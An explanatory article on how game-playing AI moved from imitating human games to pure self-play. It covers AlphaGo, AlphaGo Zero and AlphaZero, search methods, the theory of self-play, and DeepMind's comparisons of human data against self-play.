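# From AlphaGo to AlphaZero: how game-playing AI stopped learning from human games

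## The three games and how programs learned from human players

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. AlphaGo first trained by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, started with random moves, learned only by playing against itself, and became stronger than the original. Two months later DeepMind applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to Go, chess, and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The move away from human games raised the question of when a machine needs human examples and when it can do better without them, which also matters outside board games.

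### Go, chess and shogi

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones takes it off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Chess has an 8 × 8 board and six kinds of piece, each with its own way of moving. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no move can stop, and draws are common among strong players. Shogi has a 9 × 9 board and the same aim as chess, but a player who captures a piece may later use a turn to drop it back onto the board as their own.

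The three games differ in scale. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game programs, gives about 35 legal moves in a typical position in chess, 92 in shogi and 250 in Go. It gives the number of possible positions as roughly 10⁴⁷ for chess, 10⁷¹ for shogi and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go.

All three are two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and games of perfect information, where both players see the whole position. Their rules are simple enough to program, so a computer can simulate what follows from any move, which makes unlimited practice easy. The rules also determine who has won, so a program can check the result without a human judge. Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), gave definite rules and a definite goal as reasons for studying learning in a game, and added that many economically important problems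 have no such definite rules.

### Why the method that won at chess failed in Go

In principle, a program could play any of these games perfectly by following every line of moves to the end of the game. With b legal moves per position and d moves per game, there are about bᵈ such lines. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. That makes about 10¹²³ lines in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go, far too many for any computer to follow. A program therefore has to stop before the end of the game and estimate who has the better position, or look at only some of the legal moves, or both.

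Chess engines (programs that play or analyse a game) relied heavily on the estimate. For decades they looked ahead as far as time allowed and then applied a hand-written evaluation, a formula that scores a position from features such as material and king safety. Material is the simplest of these. On the usual scale a rook is worth five pawns and a bishop three, so a player who wins a rook for a bishop gains the equivalent of two pawns.

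The engine then works backwards from the scores, assuming that each side picks its best move. Suppose move A allows two replies, leading to scores of +1 and +2, while move B allows replies leading to −3 and +5. The opponent would answer B with the reply worth −3, so the engine prefers A, which guarantees at least +1. If it has already examined A, it can abandon B as soon as it finds the −3, without looking at the other reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the chosen move. Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that pruning nearly doubles the depth an engine can reach in a given time if it examines moves in the ideal order. IBM's Deep Blue used this kind of search when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

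Go programs with the same design got stuck around the middle of the amateur ranks. The size of the game was part of the reason, but the lack of a usable way to evaluate positions probably mattered more. Shogi has more than twice as many moves per position as chess, yet Silver, Hubert and colleagues note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that shogi engines of the chess type eventually beat human champions. In Go, strong players seldom capture stones, so counting them reveals little about who is ahead. A stone keeps its influence until the end of the game, often further ahead than any program could search, and Plaat reports that nobody found a rule of thumb for territory that was both fast and good enough.

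The first real advance came in 2006, with a way to judge Go positions without a formula. A program plays a position out to the end many times, using random or nearly random moves, and counts how often each side wins. If Black wins 60 playouts out of 100, the program rates the position at about 60% for Black. Monte Carlo tree search builds on this idea by exploring promising moves more often than others and averaging the evaluations of the positions that follow. Go programs rose to strong amateur level, and the best of them also narrowed their search by predicting which moves a human expert would play.

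### Three routes for human knowledge

By this time, human knowledge was entering game programs through recorded games, hand-written evaluations and opening books. Distinguishing them is useful because a program can stop using one and still use the others.

A recorded game is a series of positions, each with the move a person chose. When a program learns by imitating those moves, the records are called human demonstration data. Imitation learning, also called supervised learning from expert games, trains a neural network (a formula with very many adjustable weights) to predict the human move. If the network gives the expert's move a 10% probability, training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The result is a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability. On an empty Go board, it might put most of its probability on a few points near the corners and almost none on the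 edge. AlphaGo's imitation stage used 100,000 games by top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017).

An older and more limited use of recorded games was to set the weights in hand-written evaluation functions. Deep Blue's engineers used master games this way, as did the programmers of the shogi engine Bonanza.

People contributed to the evaluation in a different way. Silver and colleagues describe the evaluation in the chess engine Stockfish, as it stood before their matches, as a weighted sum. The engine measures features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, multiplies each by its weight, and adds the results. People chose the features, and the weights were tuned partly by hand and partly automatically. Programmers also wrote chess knowledge into the search. One common rule lets the engine skip a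 line if its side would stand well even after passing its turn, since a real move should be better than no move. That is nearly always true in chess, but in some positions every legal move does harm, and the engine needs a further rule to recognise them. Hand-made features remained in use after neural networks arrived. Before AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo took in a small number of them along with the stones on the board, as Silver and Hassabis explain in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017).

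An opening book is a stored collection of good early moves, which the engine plays without calculating. Grandmasters Miguel Illescas, John Fedorowicz and Nick de Firmian supplied Deep Blue's opening book. Engines often use an endgame tablebase too, but a computer produces it without human judgment, by working backwards through every position with up to six or seven pieces.

Relying on human experts had known weaknesses. Samuel consulted some of the best checkers players in the world and found that they were mostly unable to put their knowledge into words, or at least into words he could program. Expert opinion also changes. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, observed that backgammon and Othello experts had come to reject beliefs they had held almost unanimously within the previous twenty years. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go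 without Human Knowledge* (2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, add that expert data can be expensive or unavailable and may limit how well a program performs.

The argument that learning from human games limits a program to the level of the people who played them is strongest for programs that only imitate. AlphaGo started from amateur games and still beat Lee Sedol, because it combined imitation with search and further training.

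### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning does not need examples of correct moves. The program acts and receives a reward, and training makes actions that lead to better outcomes more likely. In Go, the obvious reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. After losing a game of 150 moves, the program has no direct indication of which moves caused the loss. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Designers can ease it with reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps such as winning a piece, but choosing those steps reintroduces human judgment.

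In self-play, a program trains on games against copies of itself. The supply of games depends only on computing power, and the opponent is always about as good as the learner. The result of each finished game also serves as a label for every position in it. A program can use these labels to train a value network, a neural network that estimates the result of the game from a position. Go programmers had never found a formula for this estimate. On AlphaGo's scale from −1 to +1, an output of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

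Both networks can guide a Monte Carlo tree search. For each move, the search tracks an average value Q, the probability P from the policy network, and the number of earlier visits N. It next visits the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). For example, two moves might have the same Q, but the first has P = 0.6 and 11 visits, while the second has P = 0.2 and one visit. If the constant of proportionality is one, their bonuses are 0.05 and 0.1, so the search next visits the second move, which it has explored less. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

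Researchers compare the strength of programs by Elo rating, a scale on which only differences matter. Under the standard formula, a player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. The stronger side therefore scores about 75% with a 200-point gap and about 91% with a 400-point gap. Comparing gaps across different games requires some care, because frequent draws in top-level chess bring the ratings closer together.

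### Self-play before AlphaGo

Self-play is nearly as old as game programming. In the 1950s Samuel had two copies of his checkers program, named Alpha and Beta, play each other on an IBM 704. Alpha adjusted its scoring formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program drastically changed Alpha's formula to get it out of a dead end. After 28 games, people described the program as a better-than-average player.

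Samuel supplied much of the program's checkers knowledge himself. He wrote the list of 38 board features from which the program picked 16 at a time, having earlier tried scoring schemes that ignored the usual checkers concepts, without success. He also kept the program from changing the term for being ahead in pieces, because with that term's sign reversed it would learn to get better at giving its pieces away. However, he deliberately left out standard openings. In his 1967 paper, he still called the feature list "man-generated". In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his postal games against the program.

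Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games. Its successor, TD-Gammon, started with random weights and learned by playing both sides. After each move, it adjusted its previous estimate of the result towards its new one. If its estimated chance of winning rose from 50% to 60% in one turn, it would rate the earlier position a little higher in future. A setting called lambda controlled how far back each correction reached, and the last correction used the actual result.

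Tesauro first gave the network only the number of checkers on each point of the board. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, at a strong intermediate level. To improve it, he added Neurogammon's hand-made features and later a short lookahead. After training, he also added a theoretical formula from the 1970s for decisions about doubling the stakes. Version 2.1, with all these additions, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. TD-Gammon's reputation as a program that taught itself from nothing fits the early experiments, but not the version that played near the world's best.

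The chess program Meep learned the weights of its evaluation function by self-play, starting from random values, and won 13 of 15 games against international masters. Giraffe reached a comparable standard by self-play with a neural network. Both still depended on features that people had designed and on an alpha-beta search with many refinements. AlphaZero used much less human input. According to Silver and colleagues, this input consisted of the rules, a network layout that matched the grid of the board, a limit on game length, and the typical number of legal moves, which set how much randomness went into exploration.

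### From Fan Hui to AlphaZero

DeepMind moved from human games to pure self-play in a little over two years. AlphaGo Master appeared around the same time as AlphaGo Zero and, according to Silver and colleagues, shared its algorithm and architecture. But Master still used human data and hand-made features, so its unbeaten run against professionals was not a success for learning from scratch.

| Date | Event | Human games in training |
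|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in London | Yes |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul | Yes |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master completes a 60–0 run of online games against top professionals, begun on 29 December | Yes |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master beats Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen | Yes |
| October 2017 | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero | No |
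| December 2017 | DeepMind releases the first AlphaZero paper, on chess, shogi and Go | No |
| December 2018 | The full AlphaZero paper appears in *Science* | No |

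## Theory: when self-play can replace human examples

AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own training examples instead of taking them from human games. Its network could learn only from moves better than those it would have picked on its own, so AlphaGo Zero used search to find them.

### How search turns a weak network into a better teacher

AlphaGo Zero combines the policy and value networks into a single network, which gives each legal move a probability p and the player to move a value v. Before each move of a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and keeps taking the move with the highest score

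Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. As before, Q is the move's average value, P its probability and N its number of visits. ΣN adds up the visits to all the legal moves. The network evaluates the new position, and the search averages that value into the Q of every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. Q starts at zero. The constant c sets how widely the search explores. Because of the factor √(ΣN), the bonus of a neglected move keeps growing, so a low probability delays a move without ruling it out.

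Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. To keep the arithmetic short, let every simulation through A return a value of 0.1 and every simulation through B a value of 0.6, and set c to 1. The network therefore favours the worse of these two moves. On the first simulation all three scores are zero, and the search takes the move with the highest probability. Eight simulations then go like this:

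| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.17 | B |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | B |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.22 | B |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.24 | B |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.26 | B |

A ends with two visits, B with six and C with none. Dividing by eight gives the search probabilities π of 25%, 75% and 0%. B now leads A by three to one, although the network had favored A by two to one. C might still be the best move, but at this rate the search would not visit it until the 44th simulation. In training, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that any move may get a visit.

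Search makes even a fully trained network much stronger. In a tournament at five seconds per move, Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it.

Training then pulls the network towards the search. It adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The middle term took the place of human games. It is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search probabilities π. When Silver and colleagues trained a network on human games for comparison, they used the same formula but set π to 1 for the move the person had played. In the example, one training step of size 1 would change the network's probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 43%, 48% and 9%. C loses a little probability although nobody has checked whether it is a good move. Real steps are much smaller, and each averages over 2,048 positions.

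The first term trains the value. The result of the finished game is z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. A single result is a noisy label, since a player can win from a bad position. Over many games, the squared error is smallest when v equals the average result, so a kind of position that wins 70% of the time should end up with a value near 0.4. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, point out that these labels are scarce. A game of 150 moves yields 150 sets of search probabilities but only one independent result. The last term discourages very large weights. Its constant c is fixed at 0.0001 and is not the same c used in the search.

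With the new probabilities, the next search starts by favouring B and can use its simulations to explore what happens after B. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network played 400 games against the best network so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network and generated the next 25,000 games.

### Policy iteration, exact and approximate

This loop is a version of policy iteration, a method that dates from 1960. A policy is a rule for choosing moves. Policy iteration works out how good each position is under the current policy, changes the policy to choose moves that lead to better positions, and repeats. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as an approximate form of this method, in which search improves the policy, the results of self-play games evaluate it, and the network stores both the improved policy and the evaluations.

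*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of improvement. A new policy improves on an old one if its expected result is at least as good from every position and strictly better from at least one. Shifting probability towards moves with higher values guarantees improvement when the values are exact, but not when they are estimated. If move X is really worth 0.3 and move Y 0.2, but the network estimates them at 0.25 and 0.35, the same procedure shifts probability to Y, the worse move, and the network then learns to imitate that choice.

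DeepMind's engineers designed the selection rule by hand, so it isn't obvious why visit counts should be good training targets. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill and colleagues, 2020) showed that the counts approximate the probabilities that give the highest average Q, minus a penalty for moving away from the network's own probabilities. The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so a long search relies more on what it has found and less on the network. For the three-move example, the exact solution is about 25%, 71% and 4%, already close to the counts after eight simulations. Go has 362 possible moves, including the pass, so a short search leaves most of them unvisited and the counts are a poor guide. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero does not guarantee improvement with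 few simulations, and that a later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, restores the guarantee by changing the training targets and how moves are chosen at the root.

Deeper lookahead can also reduce the damage from wrong values, though the theory offers less support for this in board games. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) states that an exact lookahead of D moves shrinks the largest error in the values by a factor of γᴰ, where γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95 and ten moves, the error falls to about 60% of its size. AlphaGo Zero does not discount, so γ is 1 and the bound gives no reduction at any depth. Its search produces certain values only where it reaches the end of the game, and elsewhere the evidence that search works in Go is empirical.

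### The minimax guarantee

Policy iteration explains how a program can get better at beating itself. A separate result explains why that should help against anyone else. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = V

where x and y are the two players' strategies and u is the first player's average gain. The first player has a strategy x* that secures at least V against every opponent, and the second has a strategy y* that never concedes more than V. Together they form an equilibrium, a pair from which neither player gains by changing alone. In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the players must randomise to achieve this. Go and chess don't require it, because both players see everything.

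If the players take each side equally often, the gains and losses cancel and the equilibrium player cannot lose on average. This holds against any opponent, from a beginner to a world champion, because y* is already the most damaging reply to x*. A program that has found x* therefore needs no information about how people play. Such information could still help it beat weak players by more, since x* is safe against everyone but is not tailored to exploit anyone's mistakes. In two-player zero-sum games, if two training runs find different equilibria, either strategy still secures its value against the other.

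*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind "given sufficient compute and memory". No computer has enough memory to store a separate value for each of Go's 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so a network has to generalise from the few that come up in training, and von Neumann's theorem does not limit its errors on the rest. The theory of policy iteration in games is also recent. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) calls extending policy iteration to these games a longstanding open problem, and offers a version that converges when players move simultaneously. With approximate values, it converges only up to the approximation error.

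### What a task must provide

Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, but the parts of the algorithm have other requirements too.

The search needs a fast and exact simulator. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first training run, which lasted three days. At about 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, that comes to more than a trillion simulations. If each attempt at a task took a minute in a laboratory, one machine could make about half a million attempts in a year. If the simulator is inexact, a search for the best move will also find moves that look good only because of the simulator's errors. DeepMind's later program MuZero relaxed part of this requirement. It learns its own model of how a game develops and searches inside that model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), but it still needs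 the real game to supply the experience.

The value target z requires an automatic check of the final result. Under the Chinese, Japanese and Korean rules of Go, people settle the score of a finished game, and the score is not well defined if play stops while the borders of territory are still open. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, which assign a score to any position. Without an exact check, a person or a second network would have to judge 25,000 games in every round. If a network judged them, training would reward whatever it scored highly, including results it scored highly by mistake.

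More computing power can partly make up for a slow simulator, but not for the absence of two opposed sides. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and must each choose a side. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. One self-play run may settle on left and another on right. Each resulting program will play perfectly with copies of itself, but the two will crash every time they meet. The rules of the task don't specify which side local drivers use, so a program has to learn that from people. Bakhtin and colleagues make the same point about language, arguing that a program trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not arrive at English. They conclude that even infinite computing power would not guarantee good play with humans, and they tested the idea in the seven-player board game Diplomacy.

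Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search also needs perfect information, which a zero-sum game may lack. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so the minimax guarantee covers it, but the search is unsound there and in games with simultaneous moves because it compares moves one at a time as though each had a fixed value. In rock-paper-scissors, the value of rock depends on how often the player chooses it, and a program that always settles on the move its search visited most becomes predictable. Programs for such games can still learn by self-play, but they replace the tree search with a method that computes an equilibrium for the current situation.

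A network that starts with random weights must also reach informative results by chance. This is easy in Go because the program ends every game when both players pass or after 722 moves, and the scoring then gives one side +1 and the other −1. From the first day, the network can learn which nearly finished positions tend to win. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then use those values, so the network gradually learns to evaluate positions further from the end. In a task that gives a reward only after 30 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, random play succeeds once in 10³⁰ attempts. Every outcome z is then the same, and training has no basis for preferring one move to another. A human demonstration is valuable there because it starts the learner close to a success. Reward shaping could help too, but it also relies on human judgment.

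The opponents have to become harder as the learner improves. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues derive this from the Elo formula in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). A small improvement changes the learner's chance of winning, P, in proportion to P(1 − P). Against an equal opponent this product is 0.25. It falls to about 0.08 with a lead of 400 Elo points and to 0.01 with a lead of 800, which leaves almost no learning signal. The signal also vanishes against an opponent who always wins. A copy of the learner keeps P near one half at every stage, which no fixed set of opponents could do. Problems without an opponent lack this automatic adjustment, so someone has to supply exercises of the right difficulty.

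Self-play also requires a lot of computing power. This requirement is less strict than the others, since the amount depends on the size of the game, the efficiency of the program and the strength required. But with too little computation, the search no longer chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network can't improve by learning from it.

### Cycles

Beating the previous version is useful only if the program also gets stronger in general. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game between programs splits into a transitive part, where the difference between two players' ratings decides who wins, and a cyclic part, where each player's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. Rock-paper-scissors has only the cyclic part. A learner could switch from always playing rock to always playing paper, then scissors, then rock again. After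 three rounds it would be no stronger than when it started, even though each new version always beat the previous one and would have passed AlphaGo Zero's 55% test.

Go also has enormous cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proved that it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before and the first beats the last. The proof relies on the game being long enough for players to use their early stones as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following. They do this while either side can still win, then play on to whatever result the cycle requires. Nobody plays Go like that, and such strategies are weak. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesized that the strategies of a real game form the shape of a spinning top, with cycles most common at middling strength and rare towards the best play.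 They found this shape in samples of strategies from nine games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in records from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The hypothesis would explain why simple self-play worked so well in Go. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had led them to expect. But the evidence for the hypothesis is incomplete, because counting cycles among the players in a database cannot rule out a strategy that none of them use. Researchers later built such strategies against the Go program KataGo. The usual protection is to train against a varied population of opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that this leads to steady progress in an idealised game if the population is large enough and each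 newcomer beats every member of it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of varied opponents.

### Strong play that is not perfect play

AlphaZero's results show that it can win matches, but the minimax guarantee is about perfect strategies. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that can arise. A champion may succeed without being an expert by steering each game into positions it knows.

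Zhou and Riis tested the difference on Nim, where players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available. The winning strategy is to leave heap sizes that, written in binary, have an even number of ones in every column. From heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, since 001, 011, 101 and 111 then have an even number of ones in each column. A single counter can change who is winning, so a partial view of the board gives no idea of who is ahead, whereas a view of half a Go board usually gives some idea.

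An AlphaZero-style program learned the opening move in five-heap Nim. Across positions in general, its value network distinguished wins from losses about 90% of the time with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing, even though the seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions. In one five-heap position, the policy network put 97.4% of its probability on a losing move. The search had visited the only winning move once after 65,536 simulations and about nine times after more than four million.

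Zhou and Riis traced much of the trouble to the network with two control experiments. When they replaced the networks with lookup tables on five heaps, the policy's accuracy roughly doubled. When they gave each player separate heaps, so that the odd-or-even rule no longer mattered, the policy network found the right strategy within ten rounds of training. Their program was small, with at most 100 simulations per move in training, and they do not claim to have proved that AlphaZero's method cannot learn Nim. But in 1901 a mathematician published a theorem that completely solves the game, and a few lines of code based on it never lose a won position, so human knowledge easily beat self-play here without any recorded games.

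Self-play also leaves blind spots in chess, although they seldom decide a game. Zhou and Riis give a position in which Leela Chess Zero, a public program built on AlphaZero's method, missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions. They expect a conventional alpha-beta search to find the checkmate almost at once.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared self-play with exact solvers in Connect Four and in Chomp, an impartial game in which players bite pieces from a rectangular grid and lose if they take the poisoned corner. They trained three times in each setting and checked 60 complete games. Plain AlphaZero never produced a game without an error:

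| Game | Best moves, plain AlphaZero | Perfect games, plain AlphaZero | Best moves, with solver's labels | Perfect games, with solver's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

In Connect Four, the program made its first error within the first two moves on average. It played perfectly in sample games on square Chomp boards, but those boards have an easy solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, then mirrors the opponent. Riis had suggested in later work on Nim that showing the network several recent positions would help, but this did not help in Chomp, and it made play worse on the smaller rectangular board.

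The value target may be part of the explanation. In 14.4% of the Connect Four positions that were lost for the player to move, that player still won because the opponent, a copy with the same weaknesses, made mistakes. Training then labelled these lost positions as wins. For the last two columns of the table, Kong and colleagues added the solver's best moves to the training targets. This helped far more in Chomp than in Connect Four, but it still did not produce an expert in Zhou and Riis's sense. On the 10 × 11 board, the program that had played 60 perfect games chose a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves.

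## DeepMind's own comparisons of human data and self-play

Zhou and Riis could check their Nim program against an exact solution. Nobody has one for Go, chess or shogi, so DeepMind measured its programs by their wins in matches against each other and against outside engines. Those matches show that a program can surpass all its predecessors without human games. They are much weaker evidence of how much human games had helped or hurt the earlier programs, because DeepMind nearly always changed several other things when it stopped using them.

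### AlphaGo: imitation first, then self-play

For AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues used 160,000 games played by strong amateurs on KGS, an online Go server (Quanta Magazine reported 100,000). The games contained 29.4 million positions, and the team kept a million of them for testing. After about three weeks of training, the best policy network's first choice matched the human move in 57.0% of the test positions. Other research groups had reached 44.4%.

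Better prediction did not always make AlphaGo stronger. To reach 57.0% accuracy, the network had to average its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. AlphaGo's match version used a smaller network that was 55.4% accurate and took 5 milliseconds. The more accurate network won 69% of their games without search but only 5% with search, because it could examine far fewer positions.

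In the second stage, a copy of the imitation network improved through reinforcement learning by playing about 1.28 million games in a day against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The resulting network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games, with neither side using search. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% against Pachi.

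But AlphaGo played better when the weaker imitation network guided its search. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas this kind of reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Suppose the right move is each network's second choice, and the imitation network gives it 30% while the self-play network gives it 2%. Its search bonus is then 15 times as large with the imitation network, so the search will reach it much sooner. The explanation is plausible, but Silver and colleagues did not test it. It also depends on how the self-play network learned. AlphaGo Zero's network later learned to match the way a search had divided its visits among the moves, which leaves some probability on good alternatives.

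Self-play was clearly the better source of training data for the value network. When Silver and colleagues trained the network on the KGS games, it memorised the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The 160,000 games provided only one independent result each, whereas self-play could supply as many games as the training needed. Silver and colleagues generated 30 million games, trained the network on one position from each, and got errors of 0.226 on those positions and 0.234 on new ones. Generating these games also used the imitation network, which played each game up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one random move, and the self-play network finished the game.

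A tournament between versions of AlphaGo gives some idea of what each part contributed. The complete single-machine version was rated 2,890 Elo. The rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without the fast playouts that also helped to evaluate positions, and to 2,077 when a simpler move predictor replaced the policy network, which had been trained to imitate human moves. The policy network therefore added about 800 points. That figure doesn't measure the value of the human games, because the self-play network could have done the same job, though less well, and the fast playouts had also learned from human games played on another server.

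### One network, two sources of training

The AlphaGo Zero paper contains the most direct comparison of human data and self-play. Silver and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture for three days each, one on KGS games and the other by self-play. They then tested both on a separate collection of professional games.

| Test | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
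| Matches the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network also matched 60.4% of the moves in amateur games like those it had learned from. It was the better predictor of human moves on any measure, but the self-play network was better at predicting which professional would win. (A sentence in the paper has the second result the other way round. The figures here come from its data table.)

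When both networks played with search, the human-trained one started far ahead because the self-taught one began with random moves, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a qualitatively different strategy from the human one. Any program that surpasses human players must sometimes choose different moves, because a perfect predictor of human moves would also predict their mistakes.

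In this experiment, self-play with search produced a much stronger player than imitation alone. The experiment did not test AlphaGo's combination of learning first from human games and then improving by self-play. The two players also differed in more than the source of their games. They had very different amounts of data, since the human-trained network went over a fixed set of amateur games while the self-play network produced 4.9 million new games of rising standard. Silver and colleagues also gave the error in the human-trained network's value estimates only a hundredth of the weight it had in self-play training, to stop the network from memorising results. This reduced its value error on unseen KGS games to 0.185, about half the 2016 figure.

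### What the 100–0 result measured

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee in all 100 games of a match played under the same time limits as the one in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

DeepMind then trained a second AlphaGo Zero, with twice as many layers, for 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. A separate tournament at five seconds per move produced the following ratings, where AlphaGo Fan is the version that beat Fan Hui:

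| Program | Elo rating | Human games, hand-made features and playouts | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Yes | Separate policy and value networks |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes | Separate, larger |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes | Combined, residual |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | No | Combined, residual |

AlphaGo Zero's 327-point rating lead over Master gives an expected score of about 87%, close to the 89% it scored in their match.

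The table reflects a change in network design, shown in the last column, as well as the move away from human games. AlphaGo Lee used ordinary convolutional networks, which look for the same local patterns all over the board. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, making very deep networks easier to train. It also combined policy and value in one network. To measure the effect of these two changes, Silver and colleagues trained four networks, one for each combination of old and new design, on the same two million self-play games and gave them all the same search. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value added around 600 more.

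A program with a 1,200-point Elo lead should score about 99.9%. The new architecture alone could therefore explain a 100–0 result, even if AlphaGo Zero's training games had been no better than AlphaGo Lee's. This is only an estimate, because the two designs might have differed by less with AlphaGo Lee's own search and training. Still, the 100–0 result, the most famous in the AlphaGo Zero paper, is poor evidence about human data.

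Comparing AlphaGo Zero with Master comes closer to a fair test, because Master used the same architecture and algorithm but started from human games. A footnote in the first AlphaZero paper, by Silver and colleagues, also suggests that the two programs trained for about the same length of time. Master's rating was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee's, more than three-quarters of the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, so a program that still used human games achieved most of the improvement.

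That leaves a gap of 327 points between Master and AlphaGo Zero, and three known differences: Master started its training on human games, used hand-made features and used playouts. Any of these might account for the gap. The human games may have held Master back, or they may have helped, but less than the playouts hurt. Finding out would require training two otherwise identical programs, one starting from random weights and the other from weights trained on human games. None of DeepMind's published comparisons does this.

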